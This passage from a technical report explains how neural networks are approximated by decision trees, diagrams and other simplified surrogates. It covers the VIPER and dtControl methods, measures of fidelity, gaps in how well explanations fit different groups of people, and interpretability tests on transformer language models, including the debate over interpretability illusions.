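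"Low" may also suggest that something is wrong, although a rule may require other conditions before it reports a fault. An engineer could test whether 7.98 has any special effect on the network's output by moving the pressure past that value in small steps while keeping the other readings fixed.

### VIPER and costly mistakes

Extraction is harder when a network makes a series of decisions, as in a game or a control task, because each action affects which situations come next. If a tree copies the network imperfectly, one wrong action can lead to a state that the network would never have reached and that the tree's training examples don't cover. The DAGGER algorithm addresses this by running the tree, using the network to label each state it reaches with the action the network would take, and training a new tree on all the examples collected so far.

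DAGGER gives every disagreement equal weight. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the example of a long corridor to show how badly this can go wrong. The largest reward lies just off the corridor, one step before its left end, and a slightly smaller reward lies at the right end. The best policy is to walk left and turn off there. If each end is 99 steps from the start, a policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in 99 of the 100 states it visits, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees in only one state and earns more than 99% of the maximum.

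Their own algorithm, VIPER, gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly. It uses Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the network. The weight of a state is

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward expected if the network also chooses the action in s. Suppose the two possible actions are worth 10.0 and 9.9 on an empty road, and 10 and 0 in front of an obstacle. The weights are then 0.1 and 10, so VIPER draws the obstacle example 100 times as often when it samples data to train the tree. It repeats the cycle of playing, labelling and training, and keeps the tree that performs best in testing.

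The weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score on Atari Pong, while DAGGER's needed 7,967. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

The weights are also an imperfect guide to danger. VIPER cannot give weight to a state that never occurs in its runs. If a network provides only a probability for each action, without an estimate of future reward, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability as Q. The weight then measures how strongly the network prefers its chosen action to the least likely one, and it can have a strong preference even when the choice matters little.

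Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees for four main tasks. These included toy Pong, a simplified version of the game with a wall in place of the opponent; cart-pole, in which the controller must keep a pole upright on a moving cart; and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (maximum) | 21 | Small changes in the state leave the action unchanged |
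| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum) | 250 | The paddle never misses the ball |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 (maximum) | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The cart-pole tree has one test and two actions, so anyone can follow it. The half-cheetah tree has nearly ten thousand nodes and still scores about 4% less than the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out more generally that extracted trees perform poorly when a tree is a poor approximation of the network.

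### What the proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because trees are easier to verify. For five random states in Atari Pong, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than three seconds per state. Reluplex, then a leading program for checking networks directly, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states on a comparable network, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

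For toy Pong, the researchers tried to prove that the tree never loses. Each leaf gives one action for a region of states, and between bounces the ball moves in a straight line, so they could write the game as linear inequalities. A solver then searched for a starting state in the upper half of the screen from which the paddle would miss the ball.

The solver found a case where the tree loses, although the tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses, assuming the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum.

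The cart-pole result is weaker because it covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to show that a second cart-pole controller would always settle at its target, but neither the tree nor the network always did, even though the tree had a perfect score. So they extracted a new tree from a conventional controller and proved that this one settles if it starts close enough to the target, again using an approximation of the physics.

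None of these proofs applies to the original networks. A proof about a tree depends on the tree's action in every state considered, and the network may act differently in some of them, so it could lose even if the tree's fidelity were 99.9%. The toy Pong network did not lose from the starting state where its tree lost, but Bastani and colleagues say they have "no way of knowing" whether it would lose from others.

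A proof about the tree therefore protects users only if the tree replaces the network as the controller, rather than just describing it. In toy Pong this replacement doesn't lower the score, but in half-cheetah the tree would perform worse than the network and be too large to read.

### Trees that lose nothing

A tree can exactly represent a controller that is a finite table listing the allowed actions for every state. The program dtControl, by Ashok and colleagues, keeps splitting the table until all the states in each leaf have the same allowed actions. Splitting this far would be overfitting in ordinary machine learning, but here the table contains every case the tree has to cover.

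One of their examples is a cruise controller that must never hit the car in front and should preferably stay close to it. The same table can become trees of very different sizes:

| Representation | Size | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | About 300,000 lines | All allowed actions |
| Tree with standard splits | 987 nodes | All allowed actions |
| Tree with splits based on the equations of motion | 11 nodes | All allowed actions |
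| Tree that keeps only some of the allowed actions | 3 nodes | Safe driving, but the car slows to its minimum speed |

The 3-node tree is safe because every action it keeps was allowed in the original table, but it does nothing to keep the car close to the one in front. The 11-node tree is almost as short and loses nothing from the table, but someone who knew the physics had to supply the form of its splits. This tree was clear enough for the researchers to find a bug in the original model of the car.

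Discarding allowed actions can also break a controller meant to reach a goal. Ashok and colleagues describe a state with two allowed actions, one of which leaves the system where it is. If the tree keeps only that action, the system never reaches its goal.

The size of an exact tree depends on how much structure the table contains. In the worst case, every state has a different action and needs its own leaf, which makes the tree about twice as large as the table. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) reduces the size by merging identical parts of a tree, so that several branches can lead to the same node. The diagrams were 16% smaller than trees on average. For a controller that regulates ten rooms, the number of decision nodes fell from 8,648 to 344. But another controller, with 303,427 states, still needed 72,192 decision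 nodes, so its diagram is exact but far too large for anyone to understand.

These diagrams are exact only for the states in the table. For any other state, Chakraborty and colleagues allow whatever output makes the diagram smallest. If a faulty sensor reports a state that the designers thought impossible, a search of the table finds no entry, but the diagram still returns an action.

The controllers in these studies came from programs that produce tables, not from neural networks. Listing a network's inputs is rarely practical: four sensors with 1,000 possible readings each have a trillion combinations. An exact tree may still exist, with one leaf for each region in which the same rectified linear units are above zero. The two-unit network from the previous section, f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 1.5·max(0, x − 1), is equal to a tree with three leaves:

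- If x ≤ 0, the output is 0.
- If 0 < x ≤ 1, the output is 2x.
- If x > 1, the output is 0.5x + 1.5.

This tree matches the network for every number, not just for a sample. But for the metro network, the same construction could need up to 2¹²⁸ leaves. Many of its splits would also test weighted sums of all the sensor readings, which are much harder to interpret than "pressure is low". Splits on one variable at a time are easier to read, but no finite number of them can exactly reproduce a slanted boundary such as x > y. Corbett-Clark reports that a program by Filer and Austin needed 947 box-shaped rules to reach 88% accuracy on a problem with only two inputs, while the network reached 96%.

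Thrun's method, also described in Corbett-Clark's review, produces exact rules but can leave some inputs uncovered. Each candidate rule assigns one class to a box of inputs, and the method tries to prove that the network gives that class throughout the box. If the proof fails, the method rejects the rule, even though the rule may be correct. Thrun tested this on a network with five inputs that predicts whether the tip of a robot arm is above a table. Ten rules covered 30.2% of the space within the arm's reach, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%.

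Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, include compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the tasks that modern solvers can tackle. These solvers have become at least a thousand times faster since the early 2000s, but many problems in this field are NP-hard, and scale remains an obstacle. Even when a solver finds the smallest exact description of a network, that description may still be too large to read.

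## How is the lost detail measured?

A description short enough to read usually disagrees with the network on some inputs, and researchers measure this disagreement in several ways. Two surrogates can score the same on one measure and very differently on another, and the scores always depend on which test inputs are chosen.

### Agreement rates

If a network f assigns each input to a class and g is its surrogate, the fidelity on test inputs x₁, …, x_N is

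fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ [g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where the square bracket is 1 when the models agree. Every input has the same weight, so a class that the network rarely predicts has little effect on the result. Suppose a network reports a fault on 100 of 10,000 test inputs, and compare three surrogates:

| Surrogate | Faults it shares with the network | Faults only it reports | Fidelity | Agreement on the network's faults | Matthews correlation |
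|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% | Undefined |
| B | 60 | 40 | 99.2% | 60% | 0.60 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 99.2% | 100% | 0.74 |

Surrogate A never reports a fault, yet its fidelity is 99%. B and C tie at 99.2%, although B misses 40 of the network's faults and C misses none. Agreement within a class separates them. For class k it is

fidelityₖ = (inputs that both models put in k) / (inputs that the network puts in k).

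This measure ignores false alarms. A surrogate that reported a fault on every input would agree with the network on 100% of the inputs the network labels as faults and on none of the others, so readers need the agreement figure for every class.

The Matthews correlation, which Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, recommend when one class is rare, combines the counts into one number:

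MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

Here TP is the number of inputs on which both models report a fault, TN the number on which neither does, FP the number on which only the surrogate does, and FN the number on which only the network does. The score is 1 when the models agree on every input and about 0 when their answers are unrelated. The formula weights missed faults and false alarms equally, which is a poor choice if one of them could cause an accident such as a train derailment.

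These figures don't measure whether two models agree for the same reasons. Saves and colleagues warn that equally accurate models can follow quite different internal logic. They use surrogates in a different sense, as fast stand-ins for slow simulators, but the warning applies here too. If oil temperature and motor current always rise together in the test data, one tree may split on temperature and another on current, and both will have the same fidelity. A broken temperature sensor would then affect only the first tree.

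### Numerical outputs

When the output is a number, exact agreement is rare and the size of the error matters. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where E is the average over the test inputs and Var(f(x)) is the variance of the network's output. A surrogate that always gives the network's average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

R² averages the squared errors, so a large error on a few inputs can have almost no effect on it. The engineer's straight line for the braking network, 1 − d/100, has an R² of 0.9993 if all distances from 0 to 100 metres are equally likely. If the test covers only 39 to 41 metres, R² falls slightly below zero, because the gap makes up 2.5% of that range and the network's output hardly varies over the rest of it.

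Agreement rates depend on the test inputs in the same way. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 99% of inputs has 0% fidelity on a test drawn entirely from the other 1%.

### Uncertainty within a cell

Fidelity depends on the label that a surrogate gives to each cell. Conditional entropy instead measures how uncertain the network's output remains once someone knows the cell:

H(f | cell) = −Σ_c P(c) Σₖ P(k | c) log₂ P(k | c).

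P(c) is the share of inputs in cell c, and P(k | c) is the share of those inputs that the network puts in class k. The result is in bits. A cell in which the network's answers split evenly between two classes has 1 bit of uncertainty, a cell with a 99-to-1 split has 0.08 bits, and a cell with a single answer has none. The exact input determines the network's output, so all the uncertainty comes from the abstraction.

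Suppose two abstractions each divide the inputs into two equal cells, and the network reports a fault on 10% of all inputs. In the first abstraction, it reports a fault on 10% of the inputs in each cell, while in the second it does so on 20% of the inputs in one cell and none in the other. The best label for every cell is "no fault", so both abstractions can reach 90% fidelity. But the entropy is 0.47 bits for the first and 0.36 bits for the second, because an operator using the second can rule out a fault in one cell on the test distribution.

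Entropy doesn't reflect which classes get confused, so mixing up "brake gently" and "brake hard" counts as much as mixing up "brake" and "accelerate". Estimating it also requires many samples in each cell, because a cell with only one sample always appears to have zero entropy.

For numerical outputs, the counterpart is the variance that remains inside the cells. If a description gives one number per cell, its R² cannot exceed

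1 − E[Var(f | cell)] / Var(f).

For the braking network, k equal intervals of distance give a maximum of about 1 − 1/k².

### Fidelity against size

A curve of fidelity against size shows the highest fidelity of any surrogate of size s or smaller, for each s. The curve never falls as s increases, because the smaller surrogates are still allowed. Measured curves sometimes fall, because programs don't always find the best surrogate and because researchers test the surrogates they find on new inputs.

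On the braking network, two intervals allow an R² of 0.75, five allow 0.96 and ten allow 0.99. An engineer might reasonably stop at five. The fit can improve much more slowly as detail is added, as it did for Thrun's rules about the robot arm.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured a similar trade-off for image classifiers. One way to explain a classifier's answer is to calculate the slope of its output with respect to each pixel and display the slopes as a map. For networks of rectified linear units the map tends to look grainy, because the slopes change abruptly. Many programs therefore smooth it. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the slopes over many noisy copies of the image. The smooth map then describes a different function, f̃, which acts as an unstated surrogate for the network. The explanation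 gap is the squared difference between the slopes of the two functions, added up over the inputs:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

where ∇f(x) is the list of slopes at x. This measure reacts much more strongly to sharp features than R² does. For the braking network and the engineer's straight line it is about 29, all of it from the five-centimetre gap. If the network had no gap and the description were a flat line, with the wrong slope at every distance, the result would be only 0.01.

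The smoothing programs don't produce f̃ as a separate model, so the researchers estimated the gap from the maps. They calculated each map's expected frequency, which rises with the amount of fine grain, and took the difference between the values for the smoothed and plain maps. The table gives their results, multiplied by 10,000, for a small network trained on photographs. The last two columns are for a network trained with a rounded version of the rectified linear unit.

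| Method | Graininess, ordinary units | Gap, ordinary units | Graininess, rounded units | Gap, rounded units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain slopes | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |

With ordinary units, the methods that made the map noticeably simpler also had the largest gaps. Rounding the units made the network itself smoother, which nearly halved the graininess of the plain map without creating a gap, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

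The estimate is also weaker than the definition. Moving a map sideways doesn't change its expected frequency, so a method that highlighted the wrong corner of every image could have an estimated gap of zero.

### A curve with no good middle

Some functions have no short description that is even roughly right. For example, the parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a decision tree predicts the parity of 10 bits by testing one bit at a time, and all 1,024 inputs are equally likely. A leaf reached after testing nine bits still contains two inputs, one with parity 1 and one with parity 0, so its label is right for only one of them. Leaves reached after testing fewer bits are also split evenly.

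Every tree of depth nine or less therefore has a fidelity of exactly 50%. Even a tree with 512 leaves does no better than a single leaf that always outputs "odd". At depth ten, with 1,024 leaves, fidelity is 100%. Conditional entropy likewise stays at 1 bit until the tree has tested the last input bit.

A lopsided tree can take some branches to full depth and stop early on others. If m of its leaves have tested all ten bits, then

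fidelity = 1/2 + m/2048.

Reaching 75% takes 512 full-depth leaves, and reaching 90% takes 820. A tree with 15 decision points can reach at most 50.4%. As with sin x sin y, no first split improves the result, so a program that chooses one split at a time has no basis for choosing one.

Yet parity is easy to state in words, and a network with ten rectified linear units can compute it exactly. If s is the number of ones, the output is

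max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − … − 2·max(0, s − 9),

which alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases. The tree is large only because it has to test single bits. If it could test s directly, ten splits would be enough.

### What small trees can approximate

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask which functions shallow decision trees can approximate accurately when the trees may use only a fixed set of tests. They consider a classifier with two possible answers and measure a tree's error as the probability that it disagrees with the classifier under a distribution P. They require the set of tests to be simple, in the sense that its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the tests can divide in every possible way. Thresholds on one variable meet this condition, and so do tests of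 which side of a straight line a point lies on.

Bressan and colleagues prove that exactly one of the following is then true:

- **The classifier cannot be approximated.** Under some distribution, every tree has an error above some fixed level.
- **It can be approximated, but without a general limit on depth.** Trees of any desired accuracy exist for every distribution, but no single formula gives a depth that is sufficient for each accuracy.
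- **A constant depth is sufficient.** One number limits the depth needed for every distribution and every accuracy.

The theorem rules out a classifier whose required depth rises with accuracy at the same steady rate for every distribution, such as one level each time the error halves.

The main example is a disk, where the classifier answers "yes" inside a circle and "no" outside. If the tests can only compare the horizontal position with a threshold, no tree can distinguish a point inside the disk from a point outside it that is directly above, so approximation fails. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can reach any accuracy, but it needs more lines as the inputs get closer to the circle. If no inputs fall in a narrow ring around the disk, a polygon that fits inside the ring separates the two answers perfectly. An octagon fits in a ring 10% as wide as the disk's radius, while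 a ring 1% as wide requires a polygon with 23 sides.

The slanted boundary x > y shows how much fidelity depends on the input distribution when each test uses one variable. If x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single split at x = 0.5 gives 75% fidelity. If the inputs are instead 1,000 pairs of points close to the boundary, (i + 0.1, i) and (i, i + 0.1) for i from 1 to 1,000, each split can separate at most one pair. A tree with 15 splits then leaves at least 985 pairs together and is right on only one point in each, so its fidelity is at most 51%.

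The proof shows why there are no intermediate cases. Suppose trees of some depth d can beat a coin toss by a fixed margin under every distribution. Then some mixture of these trees has a clear majority that gives the right answer on each input. A fixed number of trees, r, is enough to preserve that majority, and one larger tree can run all r in turn and output the majority answer. Its depth is at most r × d, however much accuracy is required. If there is no such d, then for any proposed formula for the depth, a mixture of increasingly difficult distributions requires deeper trees than the formula allows.

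A constant depth needn't be small. Parity of ten bits counts as constant depth because a tree with ten levels can always compute it. Any network of rectified linear units with a yes-or-no answer also counts, provided the tree's tests can use weighted sums of the inputs. Bressan and colleagues call such classifiers "interpretable", even though the exact tree for a network like the metro one could be far too large to read. They leave open how to find the trees and how many examples that would take.

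### High fidelity without the network's advantage

People often study a network because it predicts better than a simple model. A surrogate can match the network closely and still lose this advantage. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested this by training a network on each dataset and then fitting two linear models, one to the data and one, the linear surrogate, to the network's outputs. The linearity score is the R² between the network and the surrogate. The other columns below compare each model with the true values.

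| Dataset | Linearity score | Network's R² | R² of linear model fitted to data | R² of linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, y = x·sin x plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, the low score correctly indicates that no straight line describes the network. The insurance result is more troubling because the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's output but predicts costs worse than a linear model fitted without the network. The network explains only nine percentage points more variance than that linear model, and the detail the surrogate leaves out can erase that lead.

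The fitting may partly explain the surrogate's poor result. If both linear models were the best possible on the test inputs, adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network can rarely be improved so easily, so a small test set or an imperfect fit could have widened the difference between the two linear models. The general point still holds, because even the best linear surrogate cannot predict the data better than the best linear model.

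Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the 10% of homes in the lowest-income areas and the 10% in the highest. The linearity score was about 0.65 on the middle group and nearly the same on the high-income group, but only 0.29 on the low-income group. On the middle group, the network's typical error was 0.52 and the surrogate's was 0.20 larger. On the high-income group, the surrogate's error was 0.09 smaller than the network's, because the network had become unreliable and its error had risen to 0.93. The nearly unchanged linearity score did not reflect this drop in accuracy.

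### Differences between groups of people

A surrogate can also describe the network well for some people and badly for others, which an average does not show. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in general when one statistical model is fitted to a mixed population. If one group dominates, the model fits that group better than the others, and if several groups are equally common, it may fit none of them.

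Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this for surrogates. Their main measure is the largest shortfall of any group from the average,

Δ = maxⱼ (fidelity over everyone − fidelity over group j).

They trained networks on four datasets and explained the networks with methods that included three kinds of surrogate: LIME, which fits a linear model around one input at a time; a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input variable; and a small decision tree. The table shows Δ in percentage points.

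| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The shortfall was large for the law students and small in most other cases. The law data has five groups, and the worst of five tends to fall further below the average than the worst of two. The LIME figure for the law data also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

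The worse-described group can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but was only 6.9 points below average for the worse-described sex. These figures imply that the worse-described sex makes up about two-thirds of the data, so it must be the men in this census sample.

Simplifying a description can widen these differences. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted the local surrogates to fewer features on the intensive-care data, the gaps between the sexes grew. The gap for global surrogates also varied with the number of features, but the trend was less clear. SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, had no gap when it used all the network's features but had one when it used only some.

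The researchers then tried to close the gaps. Retraining LIME's linear models with extra weight on the examples they had got wrong helped on three of the four datasets. Training a tree on equal numbers of examples from each group didn't help consistently. Making the law-school network itself less biased reduced the tree's average gap in agreement between groups from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap was still 7.0 points on a measure based on how the surrogate ranks the inputs, so the apparent success depended on the measure.

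To estimate the consequences, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a network and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in the officer's accuracy between men and women. With 60,000 applicants a year, more than 200 would get a wrong decision because of the gap. The researchers took their assumptions about human behaviour from experiments on a different task, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

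Later studies have extended the finding, though none repeats the experiment exactly. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) examines gender disparities in explanations of language models, using methods that score parts of the input instead of fitting a surrogate. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) looks for causes by changing one property at a time in artificial populations. The gaps grew when the training data left out part of the disadvantaged group's range, when the same input had different implications for the two groups, and when the network lacked a relevant variable. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. The second and third effects also appeared on the income data.

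## How much is lost when a language model is simplified?

A rule such as "fault if the pressure is low" works because the pressure reading means the same thing every time. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next one, but no position in the sequence has a fixed meaning. The seventh token may be a verb in one sentence and a comma in another, and an extra word at the start shifts every later word. There are also far too many inputs to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens.

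A useful rule about text would refer to a property like "the subject is plural". No single input position contains this property, so a model that uses it must compute it and store it in its internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers therefore simplify these states instead of the inputs, then run the simplified model to check whether its outputs still match the original's.

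### Nested brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tried this on small language models they had trained on sequences of nested brackets. A closing bracket in these sequences must match the most recent bracket that is still open. After "( { }", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")", because the curly brackets are already paired.

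The models were transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer combines information from different positions through attention. It calculates a list of numbers called a query for the current position, and another list called a key for each position up to that one. For each key, it multiplies the query by the key, number by number, and adds up the products. Positions with higher totals have more influence on the result.

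The trained models had two layers and seemed to follow a method people had already worked out. The first layer estimates the nesting depth, the number of brackets open at each position. The second layer uses the depth to find the bracket that needs closing. In "( { }", the depth is 1, then 2, then 1, so the bracket to close is the most recent opening bracket at depth 1, which is "(".

Each key and query in the second layer contains 32 numbers, more than this method seems to need. Friedman and colleagues simplified them in two ways. Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most across 1,000 training sequences, and the simplified model keeps only the first few. Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each key or query with the centre of its group, so that each group works like a cell.

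The training data contained 200,000 sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The researchers tested the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. Some test sequences had a familiar structure, meaning a pattern of opening and closing that had occurred in training with other kinds of bracket. Others had new structures or deeper nesting. The table also includes a third simplification, one-hot attention, which gives all the attention to the position with the highest total.

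| Test sequences | Original's accuracy | Agreement after reducing or clustering keys and queries | Agreement with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | 100% | Nearly 100% with only four dimensions | Close |
| New structures | Nearly 100% | Clearly lower | Close |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Clearly lower | Lower |

An engineer who tested the four-dimensional version only on familiar structures would conclude that it had lost almost nothing, but it would wrongly predict that the network fails on many new ones.

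The reduced keys and queries keep coarse information about depth and lose finer distinctions. They preserve whether a depth is odd or even, which helps because the sequence between two matching brackets always has an even length. But the simplified models often attend to a bracket that is an even number of positions too early. A version with eight dimensions also did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

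One likely cause is that the researchers chose the directions and groups from training sequences, which never go deeper than ten. Adding deeper sequences might help, but singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the keys and queries vary along them, and a direction with little variation can still strongly affect the output. Suppose one feature equals 1 on half of all inputs, another equals 1 on one input in a thousand, and both are otherwise 0. Their variances are 0.25 and about 0.001, so a short description would drop the second feature even if it determined the output whenever it appeared.

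### When the simplified model does better

One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It was slightly more accurate than the original network on deeper nesting, so a person who studied the simplified version would overestimate the original's accuracy there.

The difference comes from attention that the simplification discards. Suppose the network gives 40% of its attention to the correct bracket, "(", and 30% to each of two curly brackets. The one-hot version keeps only the largest share, so it predicts ")". The original may predict "}", because the curly brackets together have 60%. Friedman and colleagues found that the original often made mistakes at high depths while still giving the correct bracket the most attention.

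Unlike the other two simplifications, one-hot attention doesn't depend on a sample of training data, but it was still unreliable on deeper nesting. It matched the network on new structures, so even a test on unfamiliar inputs would have missed the problem unless it included deeper nesting.

### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger models that predict the next character in computer code. Each model had four layers with four attention heads per layer, where a head is a separate set of keys and queries. The researchers trained the models on Java functions and tested them on more deeply nested Java and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original when the original's prediction was correct.

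Agreement was consistently lower for the other languages than for Java, but there was no clear gap for deeper nesting. The researchers suggest that real code often contains other clues about which bracket comes next, so the model doesn't have to rely on depth alone.

The gap also depended on what the model was predicting. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which depend more on nearby characters, and large for words that had already appeared in the function. When the researchers reduced one head from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help the model copy what followed. Copying requires a precise match, and the discarded dimensions apparently matter more for unfamiliar code.

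These losses come from simplifying one head out of 16. A readable description of the whole model would have to simplify many parts at once, and Friedman and colleagues warn that this might widen the gaps.

### Swapping internal states

Comparing outputs doesn't show whether a simplified account has the right steps. A network that adds three numbers might calculate (x + y) + z or x + (y + z). Both accounts match the network's outputs perfectly, but at most one describes the steps it takes.

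In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a way to test simple accounts of how a network computes its output. A researcher proposes a sequence of steps and matches each step to a location in the network. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the internal state at one of those locations from one run into the other, and let the network finish. If the account is a causal abstraction of the network, the network's output will change exactly as the account's output does when the matching step is changed in the same way.

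Suppose the network is adding 1, 2 and 3, and the researcher replaces the state at one location with the state from adding 4, 5 and 6. The output depends on what the location contributes:

| What the location contributes | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

An output of 12 supports the account in which the model first adds x and y. A single swap isn't enough to prove this account, because different accounts can predict the same output. If the second input had been 4, 5 and 3, the last two rows would both predict 12. The account is proved only if the outputs match its predictions for every pair of inputs.

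Geiger and colleagues applied the test to networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In their account, the relation between two sentences is computed from the relations between matching parts, such as "baker" and "angry baker". BERT, a transformer they had trained further for this task, classified 88.5% of test examples correctly, while an LSTM, an older type of network, classified 46.3% correctly.

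The researchers didn't expect the account to hold perfectly, so they measured how widely it held. They took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly and tried swaps between every ordered pair, a million in all. They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output. If swaps work between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C, the largest set has two members. For almost every step in the account, they found a substantial set for BERT and a much smaller one for the LSTM.

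This measure is stricter than an average, because one failed swap keeps two examples out of the same set. But it identifies the set only after testing, so it gives no rule for predicting whether the account will hold for a new sentence. It can also be too lenient, because the researchers required the account to predict a changed output for only one swap in each set. A location that has no effect on the network would pass every swap where the account predicted no change.

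Swaps were still much more selective than probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from an internal state. Geiger and colleagues found that probes could detect the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they examined, while swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so an account based on probes may include steps that don't affect the output.

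### The dispute over illusions

A property often corresponds to a weighted combination of units, called a direction, rather than to a single unit. Distributed alignment search uses training to find a direction along which swapping activations between inputs has the desired effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can create the effect it is meant to discover.

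If a and b are the internal states for two inputs, and v is a direction of length 1, swapping along v changes b to

b + (v·a − v·b) v.

Suppose a state has two numbers. The first differs between the two inputs, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second can change the output, but it is zero for both inputs. Let the two states be a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and let v = (1, 1)/√2 be the diagonal direction. Replacing b's component along v with a's turns b into (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output may change, although neither number carried the property to the output before the swap. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

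Makelov and colleagues report an example in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The model has to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, in a layer that contributes very little to the task according to earlier research. Makelov and colleagues argue that most layers of this type between two communicating parts of a network probably contain such a direction, and that it is implausible that all of these layers represent the property the direction seems to encode.

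Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They use a toy network that turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and then adds twice the second number to the third. The output is x, carried by the third number. To check for an illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and repeat the swap with what remains. Applying this to the third number leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping from x = 1 to x = 5 along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject the number that carries x.

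However, the swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. With the direction rescaled to length 1, the swap gives 5, the same as the full swap. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory also passes the rescaled check, so this toy network is too simple to settle the dispute. It does support a more general point in the reply, that a direction carrying a real signal can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore.

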